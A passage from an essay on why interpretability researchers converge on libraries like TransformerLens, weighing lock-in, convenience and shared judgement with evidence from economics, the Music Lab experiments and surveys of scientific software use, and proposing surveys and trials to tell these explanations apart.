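Built-in functions also affect which experiments people run. Suppose an experiment takes 2 hours with a built-in function and 20 with custom code, so a researcher with 40 hours can run 20 of the first kind or 2 of the second. If each built-in experiment has a 10% chance of producing a publishable result and each custom one has a 40% chance, she can expect 20 · 0.1 = 2 publishable results from the built-in experiments but only 2 · 0.4 = 0.8 from the custom ones. The built-in experiments are the sensible choice, although each is only a quarter as likely to produce a publishable result. If many people make this choice, the literature fills up with one kind of result, and reviewers may start to expect it.

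Patching the input to one head's query is easy in GPT-2 because TransformerLens has a hook for it. It is hard in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which store keys and values (the other vectors that attention uses) in compressed form. According to TransformerLens, these models have no clean split between the inputs to queries, keys and values, so the library does not offer separate hooks for them. A researcher would have to write her own code and decide what the equivalent experiment is.

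If ease of measurement shapes what researchers publish, they should keep running such experiments on GPT-2-style models and neglect DeepSeek's. Bayat Makou and colleagues patched queries and values in GPT-2 Small seven years after OpenAI released it. But they were reproducing a well-known study of that model, and the model also takes little compute to run, either of which could explain the choice. In their other reproduction, they studied a direction in the residual stream of Llama 2 that separates true statements from false ones. This direction doesn't belong to any head, and they had to write a custom function to add and subtract it. The evidence is mixed, and two studies that the developers of one package picked can't show what the field as a whole does.

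### Where shared names are harmless

Some of a library's influence needs no defence. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed situations in which people want to coordinate and can do so in more than one good way. In a convention, people follow one of these ways, expect others to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as others do.

Hook names are a harmless convention, so nobody needs epistemic reasons (reasons to think that something is true) for using them. One way to recognise such a convention is to ask whether results would stay the same if everyone changed it at once. If all users of TransformerLens swapped the names of two hooks and updated their code, every experiment would give the same result. But many results would change if they swapped the activations that those names refer to and left their code alone.

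TransformerLens partly separates its hook names from its method of weight processing. The new interface has a setting that provides the old names without the processing, so a user can adopt the names without accepting the method. But some hooks that read the residual stream before normalisation in GPT-2 read it at a later stage in OLMo 2, a newer open model that normalises elsewhere in the layer. Someone who compares the two models by hook name alone may therefore be comparing different quantities.

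### Could users reject a tool's method?

If tools shaped judgement completely, users could never reject a method that their tools had taught them. To reject a method in this sense, a user who learned it from a library must conclude, from evidence other than the method's own output, that it fails for some purpose, and then stop using it for that purpose even though the library still makes it easy. Complaints about the method don't meet this standard, and neither does a library's decision to drop it.

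Psychologists have done something like this with ideas they inherited from statistics. In studies of overconfidence, people who said they were 100% certain of their answers were right only about 80% of the time. Researchers called this a bias, which assumes that confidence in a single answer and the long-run frequency of correct answers are the same kind of probability. Gigerenzer blames this assumption on textbooks that taught statistics as if probability had only one meaning. When he and his colleagues also asked people how many of their last 50 answers were right, the overconfidence disappeared in 80 to 90% of participants. Gigerenzer was trained in the standard methods and used an experiment to challenge an assumption that came with them.

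Interpretability researchers can also use their own software to find evidence against the usual interpretation of a method's results. When Bayat Makou and colleagues patched the heads of GPT-2 Small one at a time, three "name mover" heads mattered most for choosing the right name. But when they replaced all three heads' outputs with averages, the model's score for the right name over the wrong one rose from 3.484 to 3.520, although it should have fallen if the model needed those heads. They conclude that this result doesn't show the heads to be necessary. Both experiments use ready-made functions, so the researchers found evidence against a tempting interpretation of a convenient tool's results by using that same tool. Patching remains useful for other questions, and this result isn't yet a rejection of it. Support for sparse autoencoders has fallen even though SAELens still makes them easy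 to train, which is closer to a rejection.

A defender of the strong view could reply that the critics got their standards from other tools, such as deletion experiments. But if every rejection only shows the influence of another tool, no observation could count against the view.

A weaker version of the view treats tools as necessary but not sufficient for accepting a theory. Gigerenzer and Sturm discuss an objection from philosophers who think science should track the truth, and who would see it as a disaster if institutional changes were enough to make scientists accept a theory. The weaker claim avoids this problem but is rather uninformative about interpretability, because it is obvious that nobody can judge the results of activation patching before somebody can run it.

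A more useful version of the argument is that tools affect how soon researchers find a method's flaws, but not whether they can recognise them. If so, flaws that a built-in function can expose should come to light sooner than flaws that take weeks of custom code to find. Easily exposed flaws may just be more obvious, so the fairest test would compare how quickly researchers find one known type of flaw, across several methods, before and after a library adds a function that checks for it. If they found it just as quickly without the function, even this version would be wrong.

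## Why adoption figures alone cannot decide, and what could

Any of the four explanations can account for a library that nearly everyone uses. Under lock-in, an early lead grows until newcomers have little reason to choose anything else. Researchers might also choose the library because it serves them best, because they have tested its methods and found them sound, or because its tutorials taught them what a sound method looks like. To distinguish these explanations, we need observations that are more likely under some of them than under others.

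### What a 90% share would tell us

The likelihood ratio can be used to compare two explanations, just as Tanner and Swets's listener uses it to decide whether she has heard a tone. If an observation is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the observation gives no reason to prefer either.

Imagine a survey which finds that 90% of interpretability researchers use TransformerLens. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Before seeing it, someone gives each of the four explanations a 25% chance of being the main reason for the library's popularity. She also thinks that each would produce such a high share 30% of the time. After the survey, the probability of lock-in is

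0.25 · 0.3 / (4 · 0.25 · 0.3) = 0.25,

and the same goes for the other three. The survey has changed nothing, and a larger one wouldn't help.

She might object that lock-in makes extreme shares more likely, because everyone in Arthur's model ends up with the same library, whereas people with different needs might split between several. If she gives the 90% share a probability of 0.4 under lock-in and 0.3 under each of the other explanations, the probability of lock-in rises from 25% to 0.4 / 1.3, or 31%. This small change depends entirely on her guess about how varied researchers' needs are.

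Users' reaction to bad news is more informative than adoption figures. Suppose a published test shows that a popular method misleads researchers on a common task. The table gives invented probabilities that most users will stop using the method for that task within a year, and what an observer should believe if they do or don't.

| Main reason for the library's popularity | Probability that most users stop | Belief if they stop | Belief if they carry on |
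|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | 0.2 | 13% | 33% |
| Better service | 0.3 | 19% | 29% |
| Shared judgement | 0.8 | 50% | 8% |
| Tools and standards forming together | 0.3 | 19% | 29% |

If most users stop, which has a probability of 0.8 under shared judgement and 0.2 under lock-in, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the probability of shared judgement rises from 25% to about 57%. If they carry on, it falls to about 8%.

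She should write down the probabilities before she knows the result, because it is easy to decide afterwards that her favourite explanation predicted it. She should also be careful about combining observations. The researchers who say they checked a method may be the same ones who abandon it after a bad test, so multiplying the two ratios could count some of the evidence twice.

### The reflection problem

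If nearly everyone in one laboratory uses TransformerLens and hardly anyone in another does, people may be copying their colleagues, but this is hard to infer from behaviour alone. Manski (1993) demonstrated the difficulty in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* and called it the reflection problem. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however long they watched, which one causes the other to move.

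Manski distinguishes three reasons why people in a group may behave alike. An endogenous effect occurs when a person becomes more likely to do something because others in the group do it. A contextual effect occurs when a person responds to the other members' characteristics rather than their behaviour. Correlated effects occur when members act alike without influencing each other, because they have similar backgrounds or face the same conditions.

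Here are two imaginary laboratories:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members who study small models | 75% | 25% |
| TransformerLens use among them | 90% | 70% |
| TransformerLens use among members who study large models | 50% | 30% |
| TransformerLens use overall | 80% | 40% |

Studying small models raises use of the library by 40 percentage points in both laboratories. But among people who study the same kind of model, those in laboratory A are also 20 percentage points more likely to use it than those in the other laboratory.

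Copying could explain this. Overall use is 40 points higher in A, so the pattern fits if each extra point of use among colleagues adds half a point to a person's own chance of using the library:

chance of use = 0.1 + 0.4 · (1 if the person studies small models) + 0.5 · (overall use in the laboratory).

For someone who studies small models in A, this gives 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.9, as in the table. But a contextual effect fits equally well. A laboratory where many people study small models may have a lot of spare code for them, which is easiest to run in TransformerLens whether or not the colleagues still use it:

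chance of use = 0.2 + 0.4 · (1 if the person studies small models) + 0.4 · (share of members who study small models).

This also gives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.9 and reproduces the other three figures. A correlated effect also reproduces all four figures if A's supervisor teaches the library and this adds 20 points to everyone's chance of using it. Counting more people in these laboratories would only make these percentages more precise.

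The difference matters to anyone who wants to change what people use. Suppose a course in nnsight lowers everyone's own inclination towards TransformerLens by 10 points. If people copy each other, each person who leaves also makes the others less likely to stay, so use falls by 0.1 / (1 − 0.5), or 20 points, compared with 10 points without copying.

The example also assumes that we know whom people copy. A doctoral student might follow her laboratory, her co-authors or the people she took a course with. In the working-paper version of the article, Manski (1991) proved that someone who doesn't already know how people form such groups can't work it out from their behaviour, or even establish that they influence each other. He thought this was why economists and sociologists could keep disagreeing about social influence for decades. Econometricians have since found settings where they can measure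 this influence, such as when an institution assigns people to groups at random.

As Manski points out in the lecture, a person's choice shows only that she likes the chosen option at least as much as the others open to her. If a researcher has never heard of nnsight, her choice of TransformerLens doesn't show which of the two she would prefer.

### The shape of the adoption curve

How quickly a library spread might be more informative than its final share. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2009) argues that each of three kinds of diffusion produces a characteristic pattern in the adoption curve, even when people differ from one another. Let p be the share of researchers who already use the library, and let a be a constant that sets the speed.

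In contagion, people adopt something after coming into contact with a user, much as they catch a cold. In the simplest version, the growth rate is

a · p · (1 − p),

because a new adoption requires a meeting between a user and a non-user. Growth is 0.09a when 10% use the library, 0.25a at 50% and 0.09a again at 90%, which gives a symmetrical S-shaped curve. If some people catch on more easily than others, they tend to adopt early and leave the slower ones behind, so growth peaks before the halfway point. Growth that is still speeding up after half the field has adopted is therefore evidence against simple contagion.

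Under social influence, each person adopts once the share of people who have already adopted, p, reaches that person's threshold. Adoption grows at the rate a · (F(p) − p), where a is a constant and F(p) is the share of people whose threshold is p or lower. Depending on where the thresholds lie, adoption can speed up at almost any point or stop for good.

In social learning, people wait for evidence of how well the library has worked for others. Adoption then depends on the users' accumulated experience, r, and grows at the rate a · (F(r) − p). It often starts slowly and then accelerates sharply, because r keeps growing even when the number of users doesn't.

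If 20 researchers in a field of 100 adopt a new library immediately and the other 80 wait, what happens next depends on what the 80 are waiting for. If each is waiting until 25 people use it, adoption will stay at 20. If they want to see a combined 60 years of other people's experience with it, the 20 users will provide that in three years, and adoption will resume. If adoption spread by contagion, it would not pause in this way.

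Other things, such as a better tutorial or a new version, can also restart adoption. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, compared social learning with a model in which economic inequality makes people adopt at different times. They found that both models were consistent with the typical adoption curve and the typical spread across a map, and concluded that choosing between them requires more information about the context.

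Even a perfect adoption curve would not settle why researchers converged on the same library. Evidence of social influence would favour lock-in, but if the evidence pointed to social learning, we still wouldn't know what researchers had learned. They may have seen that the library saves time, which would support the better-service account, or that its methods give valid answers, which would support shared judgement. And if they learned what a good result looks like from using the library, they may have counted the wrong things as successes.

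A test of the curve's shape would also need more data than interpretability is likely to have. To see whether growth is still speeding up, we have to compare at least two periods. Suppose 100 researchers first use a library in one half-year and 115 in the next. Counts like these typically vary by about their square root, so the uncertainty in the difference is √(100 + 115), or about 15, which is as large as the difference. For a 15% rise to be twice its uncertainty, the counts would have to be about 380 and 440.

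The test would therefore need 820 dated first uses in a single year. The commenter on Manifund found a little over 500 public repositories that relied on TransformerLens, and those had accumulated over several years. Colleagues also tend to choose software together. If they always did so in groups of five, the test would need five times as many people, or about 4,100. We would also have to know how many researchers could have adopted the library in each period, while the size of the field was changing. A plateau lasting several years might still be visible, but subtler differences in the shape of the adoption curve probably wouldn't be.

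### Music Lab

Another approach is to run the same process several times. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, explain why with the example of Harry Potter. Eight publishers rejected the first book before it sold millions of copies. A fan may say it succeeded because it was what people wanted, while a sceptic thinks it had a lucky start. If we could rerun history and the book succeeded every time, the fan would have a strong case, but if it succeeded only sometimes, chance must have played a part.

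For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website, Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Their two experiments, run between October 2004 and March 2005, had 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers.

In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided everyone else among eight separate "worlds" of about 700. People in a world could also see how often others in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most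 downloaded songs at the top.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, each of the eight worlds was more unequal than the independent group. Inequality was higher in the second experiment than in the first.

The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between pairs of worlds. If a song had shares of 2%, 5% and 8% in three worlds, the differences would be 3, 3 and 6 percentage points, which average 4. Even without social influence, two groups will differ a little by chance, so the researchers split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times to see by how much. The eight worlds differed by more than that in both experiments, and the effect was again larger in the second.

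The experiment measured each song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly in the other worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If the same holds for interpretability libraries, a very popular one is probably not terrible, but it could easily have been the second or third choice among people who chose alone. This measure of quality reflects only appeal to the participants, so repeating the experiment with libraries would still not show which libraries' methods are valid.

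Salganik and Watts report similar results from a third experiment, with 2,930 people whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different. According to Salganik's *musiclab* page, the project's anonymised data are public.

Social influence could be stronger among researchers than among visitors to Music Lab, because a library, unlike a song, becomes more useful when colleagues adopt it. It could also be weaker, because the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, while someone about to spend a year on a project has more reason to compare the options. The second experiment also made popular songs more prominent on the page, so it can't separate trust in the download counts from a habit of clicking whatever comes first.

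### A trial with training cohorts

The first two Music Lab experiments had about 7,000 participants each, with about 700 per world, and interpretability probably has too few newcomers to fill even a few worlds of that size. But training courses teach new researchers in small cohorts, and their organisers could randomly assign each cohort to learn either TransformerLens or nnsight first. Assigning whole cohorts makes sense because classmates help each other with code. Every cohort would have the same teachers, exercises and lessons on method validity. A few months later, the participants would start a new project and choose their own software.

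Suppose 85% of participants who learned TransformerLens first choose TransformerLens for the project, compared with 35% of those who learned nnsight first. Because participants were randomly assigned their first library, differences in background can't easily explain the gap. If nobody deliberately avoids the library they were taught, 35% of participants would choose TransformerLens whichever they learned first, 15% would choose nnsight whichever they learned first, and the remaining 50% would choose the one they learned first.

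The 50% who stayed may have done so because rewriting their code was too much work. To test this, the organisers could give a random half of the participants a program that translates their old notebooks. They could also randomly assign participants to work alone or with a partner from outside the course. If many more people choose TransformerLens when they have a partner, they care about what others use.

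Testing whether tools shape standards requires a different measurement. Before and after the course, participants would rate short descriptions of experiments, with library names removed. Some would use methods that only one of the two libraries makes easy. If each group comes to rate the methods its own library makes easy more highly, although both had the same lessons on validity, the software has affected their judgement. The organisers could then test whether judgement affects choices by showing a random half of each cohort that a built-in method gives the wrong answer on the task they are about to study.

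To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 points, such as 60% against 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 94 people in each group if participants chose independently. But members of a cohort influence each other. If cohorts have 15 people and the correlation between classmates' choices is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + 14 · 0.1 = 2.4 times as many people, or about 226 per group and 30 cohorts in total. A few course providers might manage this together over several years. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take more than 120 cohorts, which is probably out of reach.

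Cohorts could also serve as very small Music Lab worlds. The organisers would teach both libraries to more cohorts, and in half of these people would see their classmates' choices as they were made, while in the rest they would choose privately. If people choose independently and like the two libraries equally, the share choosing TransformerLens in a cohort of 15 should typically be within about 13 points of 50%. If that share varied much more among the cohorts with visible choices than among the private ones, it would show that people follow their classmates.

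However, the trial couldn't recreate the conditions of 2022, because participants who learned nnsight first would still find plenty of TransformerLens notebooks online. The results would show how much a researcher's first library matters now, but not which library would have become standard if nnsight had come first.

### Results that would count against each account

Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, concludes that progress requires richer data, including experiments, because many different processes can produce the same outcome. Without an experiment, one can still look for results that would count against an account. Each cell of the table gives one such result for the account at the top of its column.

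| Observation | Lock-in | Better service | Shared judgement | Tools and standards together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons users give | Most would choose the library even if nobody else used it | Many find a rival easier to use but stay | Few can name a test of the methods or anyone who ran one | Newcomers apply the same standards before and after training |
| Link between use and accuracy | Users move to a more accurate library while their colleagues stay | Users accept slower software to avoid errors they would never notice | The more accurate libraries and methods are no more popular | Use follows accuracy just as closely on tests that no library makes easy |
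| Response to a changed default | Many override it although their colleagues accept it | Users accept a default that makes their work harder | People whose conclusions depend on the setting don't check it | People trained before and after the change judge results alike |
| Response to a discovered error | Users leave without waiting for their colleagues | Users give up a convenient method for a laborious one | Most carry on as before | People trained on the method drop it as quickly as outsiders do |
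| Survival of results in other software | None | None | Many results disappear | Results survive in software that divides models differently |
| Convergence among outside groups | Groups with no shared code or contacts choose the same library | Groups with the same needs choose different libraries and remain satisfied | Outside groups test the methods and reject them | Groups trained on different tools arrive at the same standards |

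The reasons people give are the easiest of these to collect, but many users won't answer a survey. Manski recommends first working out what can be concluded from the data without any assumptions about the missing answers. If 40% of users reply and 70% of them say they relied on a test of the methods, that is 28% of all users. All or none of the other 60% might have said the same, so the share of all users who would give this answer is between 28% and 88%. We can narrow the range only by assuming something about the people who didn't reply, and the stronger the assumption, the less credible the result. People may also give a more respectable reason than the real one.

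If widely used libraries are more accurate, the reason could be that researchers choose accurate libraries, or that more users report more bugs. The order of events can help distinguish these explanations. If a library became accurate only after it became popular, its accuracy can't explain why people first chose it.

Changed defaults can help distinguish lock-in from shared judgement because the maintainers choose when to make the change, and everyone who upgrades faces it. Most users have no reason to check a setting that doesn't affect their conclusions, so the informative cases are researchers whose results depend on it. When someone discovers an error, the informative cases are likewise researchers whose results depend on the faulty method. It also matters whether people abandon the library or only that method.

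Checking whether results reproduce in other software is little help in determining whether a library became standard through lock-in or because it serves researchers better, since it could compute everything correctly in either case. If a result doesn't reproduce, one of the packages may contain a mistake, or the result may depend on a setting such as weight processing. If it does, the software is probably accurate, but the method may still be invalid.

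Agreement among outside groups could be the strongest evidence for shared judgement, because it comes close to Miller's condition of social diversity. But groups that are really outside are hard to find. Even researchers at Anthropic, who had Garcon and didn't need TransformerLens, may not qualify, because Nanda modelled TransformerLens on Garcon. If they and TransformerLens users favour the same methods, both groups may have inherited them from the same few people.

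## Whether scientists choose software for its accuracy

Nobody has yet collected most of these observations for interpretability, but there is evidence from other sciences on the reasons users give for choosing software and on whether more popular tools are more accurate.

### Why ecologists chose their software

Species distribution modelling uses sightings of a plant or animal, and the conditions where it was seen, to predict where it can live. In the summer of 2011, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere surveyed people who do this work. Joppa, Harper and colleagues used the answers in *Troubling Trends in Scientific Software Use* (2013) to warn that "blind trust" is dangerous when choosing research software. Ahmed, McInerny and colleagues reported the whole survey in *Scientists and software* (2015).

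The researchers interviewed 19 scientists and then posted a 50-question survey online for a month. They asked more than 130 people in the field to answer it and pass it on, and posted links on blogs and software user forums. Ahmed and colleagues count 364 completed responses, almost three quarters of them from people at academic institutions. Joppa mentions more than 400 modellers in a later article, and *Software search is not a science, even among scientists* (Hucka and Graham, 2016) gives 596. The larger figures may include people who started the survey but didn't finish it.

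Joppa gives some of the reasons people chose their software, and Hucka and Graham give others. The only two figures they both report are for close colleagues and personal recommendations, and they agree on both.

| Reason for choosing the software | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications had validated it against other methods | Nearly 30% |
| "I tried lots of software and this is the best" | 18% |
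| Recommendation from a close colleague | 18% |
| Personal recommendation | 9% |
| Other | 9% |
| The respondent had validated it against other methods | 8% |
| The developer is well respected | 7% |
| Recommendation through a training course | 7% |
| A good presentation or paper | 4% |
| A reviewer suggested it | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently give several reasons. The table also leaves out the most common reasons, which Ahmed and colleagues list in order: the software was free, versatile, the easiest way to do the analysis, the most recognised tool in the discipline, and the only tool the respondent knew how to use. The first three fit the better-service account. The fourth could reflect a network effect, and the fifth a switching cost.

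The two most popular programs were R, a programming language for statistics (used by 81%), and MaxEnt, a click-and-run program (64%). Among users of click-and-run programs, 57% cited peer-reviewed validation as a reason for their choice. If this figure and the overall 30% both describe the 364 respondents, of whom 147 preferred such programs, then only about 12% of the other 217 gave that reason. People who write less code may depend more on published checks. But MaxEnt also implements a single method, which a published comparison can test directly, whereas nobody can validate everything people do in R.

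Joppa thinks trust in peer review is misplaced because reviewers rarely examine code. As a doctoral student, he made the same mistake himself when he ran someone else's program because he knew the scientist, a reputable journal had published results from it, and many people had already used it. His criticism is fair if "validated" only means that a paper using the software passed review. But it is too harsh if the paper compared the program's predictions with those of other methods, which can expose errors without anyone reading the code.

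The survey also shows that people can use software heavily while doubting its methods. Three quarters of respondents agreed that species distribution models can provide valuable predictions, but two thirds thought the methods needed improvement, and only 13% agreed that they adequately accounted for uncertainty. Few respondents had stopped using a program. The survey may undercount those who had, since the researchers recruited some respondents through software user forums, where people who have given up on a program are rare.

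People's choice of program also revealed little about which type of method they preferred. Users of both click-and-run and code-based software relied on correlative methods, which look for statistical links between a species and its surroundings. Code-based software can also run mechanistic models, which represent the processes that let a species survive, but no respondent mentioned one. Ahmed and colleagues ask whether correlative methods are popular because they give more useful results when information is limited, or because they are easier to automate. If they are popular because they are easier to automate, the software has influenced the field's methods, as we would expect under the fourth account. But mechanistic modellers may not have answered the survey because they did not consider themselves part of the field.

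### How scientists find software

Hucka and Graham surveyed mainly astronomers and systems biologists in late 2015. Only about 3% responded (69 of at least 2,300 people), so the results are only suggestive. The three most common ways of finding ready-to-run software were searching the web, asking colleagues and reading the literature. Of the respondents who developed software, 80% asked colleagues, compared with 92% of those who didn't.

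Respondents also rated the criteria they used when looking for software. Specific features were of at least average importance to 96% of them, supported data formats to 93%, price to 91%, apparent quality to 90%, ease of learning to 81% and other people's opinions to 64%. Colleagues therefore seem to matter more for finding software than for deciding whether to use it, which is Hucka and Graham's explanation of the difference.

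Apparent quality is the closest of these criteria to accuracy, but it could equally mean that a program rarely crashes. Hucka and Graham asked what a catalogue of software should contain, and test cases and measures of code quality ranked surprisingly low, even among developers. Hucka and Graham suggest that developers may expect to inspect the code themselves.

They also describe a larger survey by Lawrence and colleagues about science gateways, websites that give researchers access to shared software and computing. When asked for the three most important factors in adopting a new technology, 49% of respondents chose documentation, 31% reliability and 20% an existing user community. Network effects therefore matter to some scientists, though most don't put them among their top three factors.

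### Popularity and accuracy in bioinformatics

None of these surveys measured whether the popular programs were accurate. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice* (Gardner, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) examined accuracy by pooling independent tests of bioinformatics tools, which biologists use for tasks such as comparing DNA sequences.

They accepted an article only if its main purpose was to compare tools, its authors were reasonably neutral, and its test data and measures were sensible. They began with ten suitable articles and wrote a program that scored other articles by how often their titles and abstracts used words typical of such comparisons. They read the highest-scoring articles, added the suitable ones to their examples and repeated the search. This gave them 68 articles from 2005 to 2020, with 133 benchmarks covering 498 tools.

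The benchmarks measured accuracy in different ways, so Gardner and colleagues used only each tool's rank. If a tool came in position r among n tools, its score was

1 − (r − 1) / (n − 1).

A tool that came second of five in one benchmark would score 0.75. If it also came third of eleven in another, it would score 0.8 and average 0.775. They then compared these averages with other facts about the tools using Spearman's rho, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

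| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Version number | 0.15 |
| Number of people who contributed code | 0.21 |
| Number of recorded changes to the code | 0.22 |
| Number of copies other people made of the project (forks) | 0.23 |
| Number of reported problems and requests (issues) | 0.23 |
| Citations, author's reputation, journal's standing, tool's age | Generally no significant correlation |

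The study measured the reputation of a tool's corresponding author by citation-based indices, and the journal's standing by a similar index. A tool's speed did not predict its accuracy either.

The correlation between development and accuracy is 0.22, which is quite weak, although Gardner and colleagues call the relationship strong. If both quantities were normally distributed, someone who always picked the tool with more recorded changes would get the more accurate of two tools about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The relationship is informative about tools in general, but it is little help in choosing between two of them.

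One suggested explanation for why citations don't track accuracy is that early tools have a lasting advantage. An early tool seems new and important, so it is more likely to appear in a leading journal. Later developers have to compare their tools with it to get published, which earns it more citations even if nobody maintains it. This resembles lock-in, but a paper that cites an old tool to show that a new one is better provides little evidence that researchers are stuck with the old one.

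### Ease of installation

Gardner and colleagues also mention user-friendliness as a possible reason for high citation counts. In *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability*, Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2019) tested one part of this, ease of installation, by giving students up to two hours to install each of 98 randomly chosen biology tools. About half took 15 minutes or less, but 28% could not be installed. The tools the students managed to install had significantly more citations.

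This supports the better-service account, since a researcher can't use a tool that she can't install, however accurate it is. But the students tested the tools after other researchers had cited the papers, so the tools may have become popular before they became easy to install. Developers have more reason to maintain a tool that many people use, and users may report installation problems. Well-funded groups may also write both better papers and better installation instructions.

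Ease of installation probably has little effect on whether researchers choose TransformerLens or nnsight, because both install with a single command. It may explain why researchers use these libraries instead of the code released with individual papers. In Mangul and colleagues' test, tools from well-maintained package managers always installed, while 32% of the others had problems. *Improving the usability and archival stability of bioinformatics software*, a shorter article on the same project, reports that installation took eight commands on average, although the average manual listed only 3.9.

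### Does this show lock-in?

Few ecologists validated their software themselves, and highly cited bioinformatics tools are not noticeably more accurate than others. There are several problems with concluding from these findings that scientific software becomes popular through lock-in.

People may leave out reasons they take for granted. Passengers rarely say they chose an airline because it was safe, since they assume that all the airlines they considered were. Similarly, an ecologist may rule out programs she thinks are inaccurate, choose a free one from the rest, and write on the questionnaire only that she chose it because it was free.

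Relying on published tests is also an epistemic reason for choosing software (see the discussion of expert testimony). If 8% of the 364 respondents had validated their software, the work of those 29 people could be enough for everyone else, provided they had published it. But we don't know how many of the people who cited peer-reviewed validation could have named the study. A colleague's recommendation is just as ambiguous, because the colleague may have tested several programs or only ever used one.

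The lack of a detectable correlation between citations and accuracy could partly reflect poor measurement. With 498 tools, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.09, so a measured correlation of 0.09 would be at the edge of significance and compatible with a true value of up to about 0.18. Noise in the benchmarks would raise that limit. If half the variation in the accuracy scores were noise, the measured correlation would be only √0.5, or 71%, of the true one, and the limit would be 0.18 / 0.71 = 0.25. The noise can't have been overwhelming, since the correlations between accuracy and development were still detectable, but a weak link between citations and accuracy could have been missed.

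Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. If five tools are right in 95.0%, 95.1%, 95.2%, 95.3% and 95.4% of cases, their rank scores still run from 0 to 1. A biologist who ignores these differences and picks the easiest tool isn't neglecting accuracy. If many benchmarks were like this, the correlation would be close to zero even though people avoided every seriously inaccurate tool.

Even if researchers ignored accuracy, they might still choose whichever tool was easiest to use, regardless of what others used. To establish lock-in, we would need evidence that they would have preferred another tool if the popular one had not been popular. Neither the surveys nor the benchmarks provide that. They do weaken the shared-judgement account, because if it were true, we would expect more people to mention their own tests and a clearer link between popularity and accuracy.

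### What sustained development suggests

The finding about development is compatible with lock-in if it reflects Arthur's learning by using, in which a tool's early lead attracts users who help improve it. Two of the development measures, forks and issues, also depend partly on how many people use a tool. So more accurate tools may tend to have more active users, even if they aren't cited more.

On the better-service account, users could get accuracy as a by-product. Developers who keep working on a tool tend to correct its errors as well as improve its documentation and keep it compatible with other software. A researcher who picks the tool because it still works on her new computer therefore also slightly improves her chances of getting the right answer.

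The finding modestly supports the shared-judgement explanation. Anyone can look up how many people have contributed to a project, and a researcher who prefers well-maintained software has a weak reason to expect it to be accurate. If many researchers rely on contributor counts, their agreement reflects some evidence about accuracy, even if none of them has tested the software. But since they would all be relying on the same weak evidence, the number who agree would add little.

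Gardner and colleagues took the benchmarks' standards as given, so their study can't show whether tools shaped biologists' standards. They did find a hint that a field's standards influence which tools people can choose from. Far fewer tools than expected by chance had both middling speed and middling accuracy. They suspect that developers, reviewers and editors are reluctant to publish such tools, but could not confirm this.

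TransformerLens has had several years of development and three major versions, which is a small reason to expect its code to be accurate and an even smaller one to expect its methods to be suitable. The bioinformatics benchmarks compared a tool's predictions with answers that experts had compiled, so an unsuitable method would score badly even if its code had no errors. Researchers have no such answers for how GPT-2 works, so years of further development might correct the library's code without revealing that a method is unsuitable.

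### Evidence about interpretability users

When the TransformerLens developers announced version 3.0 in April 2026, they promised a user survey within a couple of weeks. No results appear to be public. The survey was meant to collect feedback, so it may not cover why people chose the library, and it is unlikely to reach many people who chose another one.

There also seems to be no count of which libraries interpretability papers use. In their review, Sawant and Krejčí recorded each paper's model type, technique, model scale and whether an open-source implementation was available, but not the library. The Manifund commenter's figure of more than 500 repositories covers only TransformerLens and doesn't distinguish published research from student exercises.

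A short questionnaire could fill some of this gap:

1. Which interpretability libraries had you heard of when you started your latest project, and which had you tried?
2. Why did you choose the one you used? (People would answer in their own words before seeing any list.)
3. Which would you have chosen if your closest colleagues had all used a different one?
4. Which method produced your main result, and what evidence do you know of that it suits that purpose? Please name a publication or describe a test.
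5. Have you compared the library's output with that of the original model or another library, and what did you find?
6. If another library proved more accurate for your work but switching took two weeks, would you switch?

The third question is about lock-in, and the fourth is about shared judgement of a method. The ecologists' survey could not separate that judgement from approval of a program. Asking people to name the evidence would also show how many rely on a test that actually exists. The sixth question is hypothetical, so its answers should carry the least weight.

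The organisers should draw a random sample of interpretability papers and send the questionnaire to their authors, including those who wrote their own software. They should not recruit through any library's user forum. If 400 people replied and 30% named a relevant test, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, but a low response rate could easily cause a larger error.

The same sample could also be used to count how many papers use each package. Python programs normally name the packages they load, so a script could search each paper's public code for TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene. With 300 papers, a share of 60% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The script should also record which methods the code runs, and list SAELens separately because people use it alongside the others. The count would miss papers without public code, probably including many from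 companies.

A neutral benchmark would then have to measure the libraries' accuracy. For each of, say, 20 model architectures, a team with no stake in any library would compute activations and patching results directly in PyTorch and compare them with each library's output. To test the methods too, the team could build small models that run a known algorithm and ask newcomers to follow each library's tutorial to find the parts responsible. This second test would also catch mistakes caused by defaults and unclear instructions, which comparing outputs would miss.

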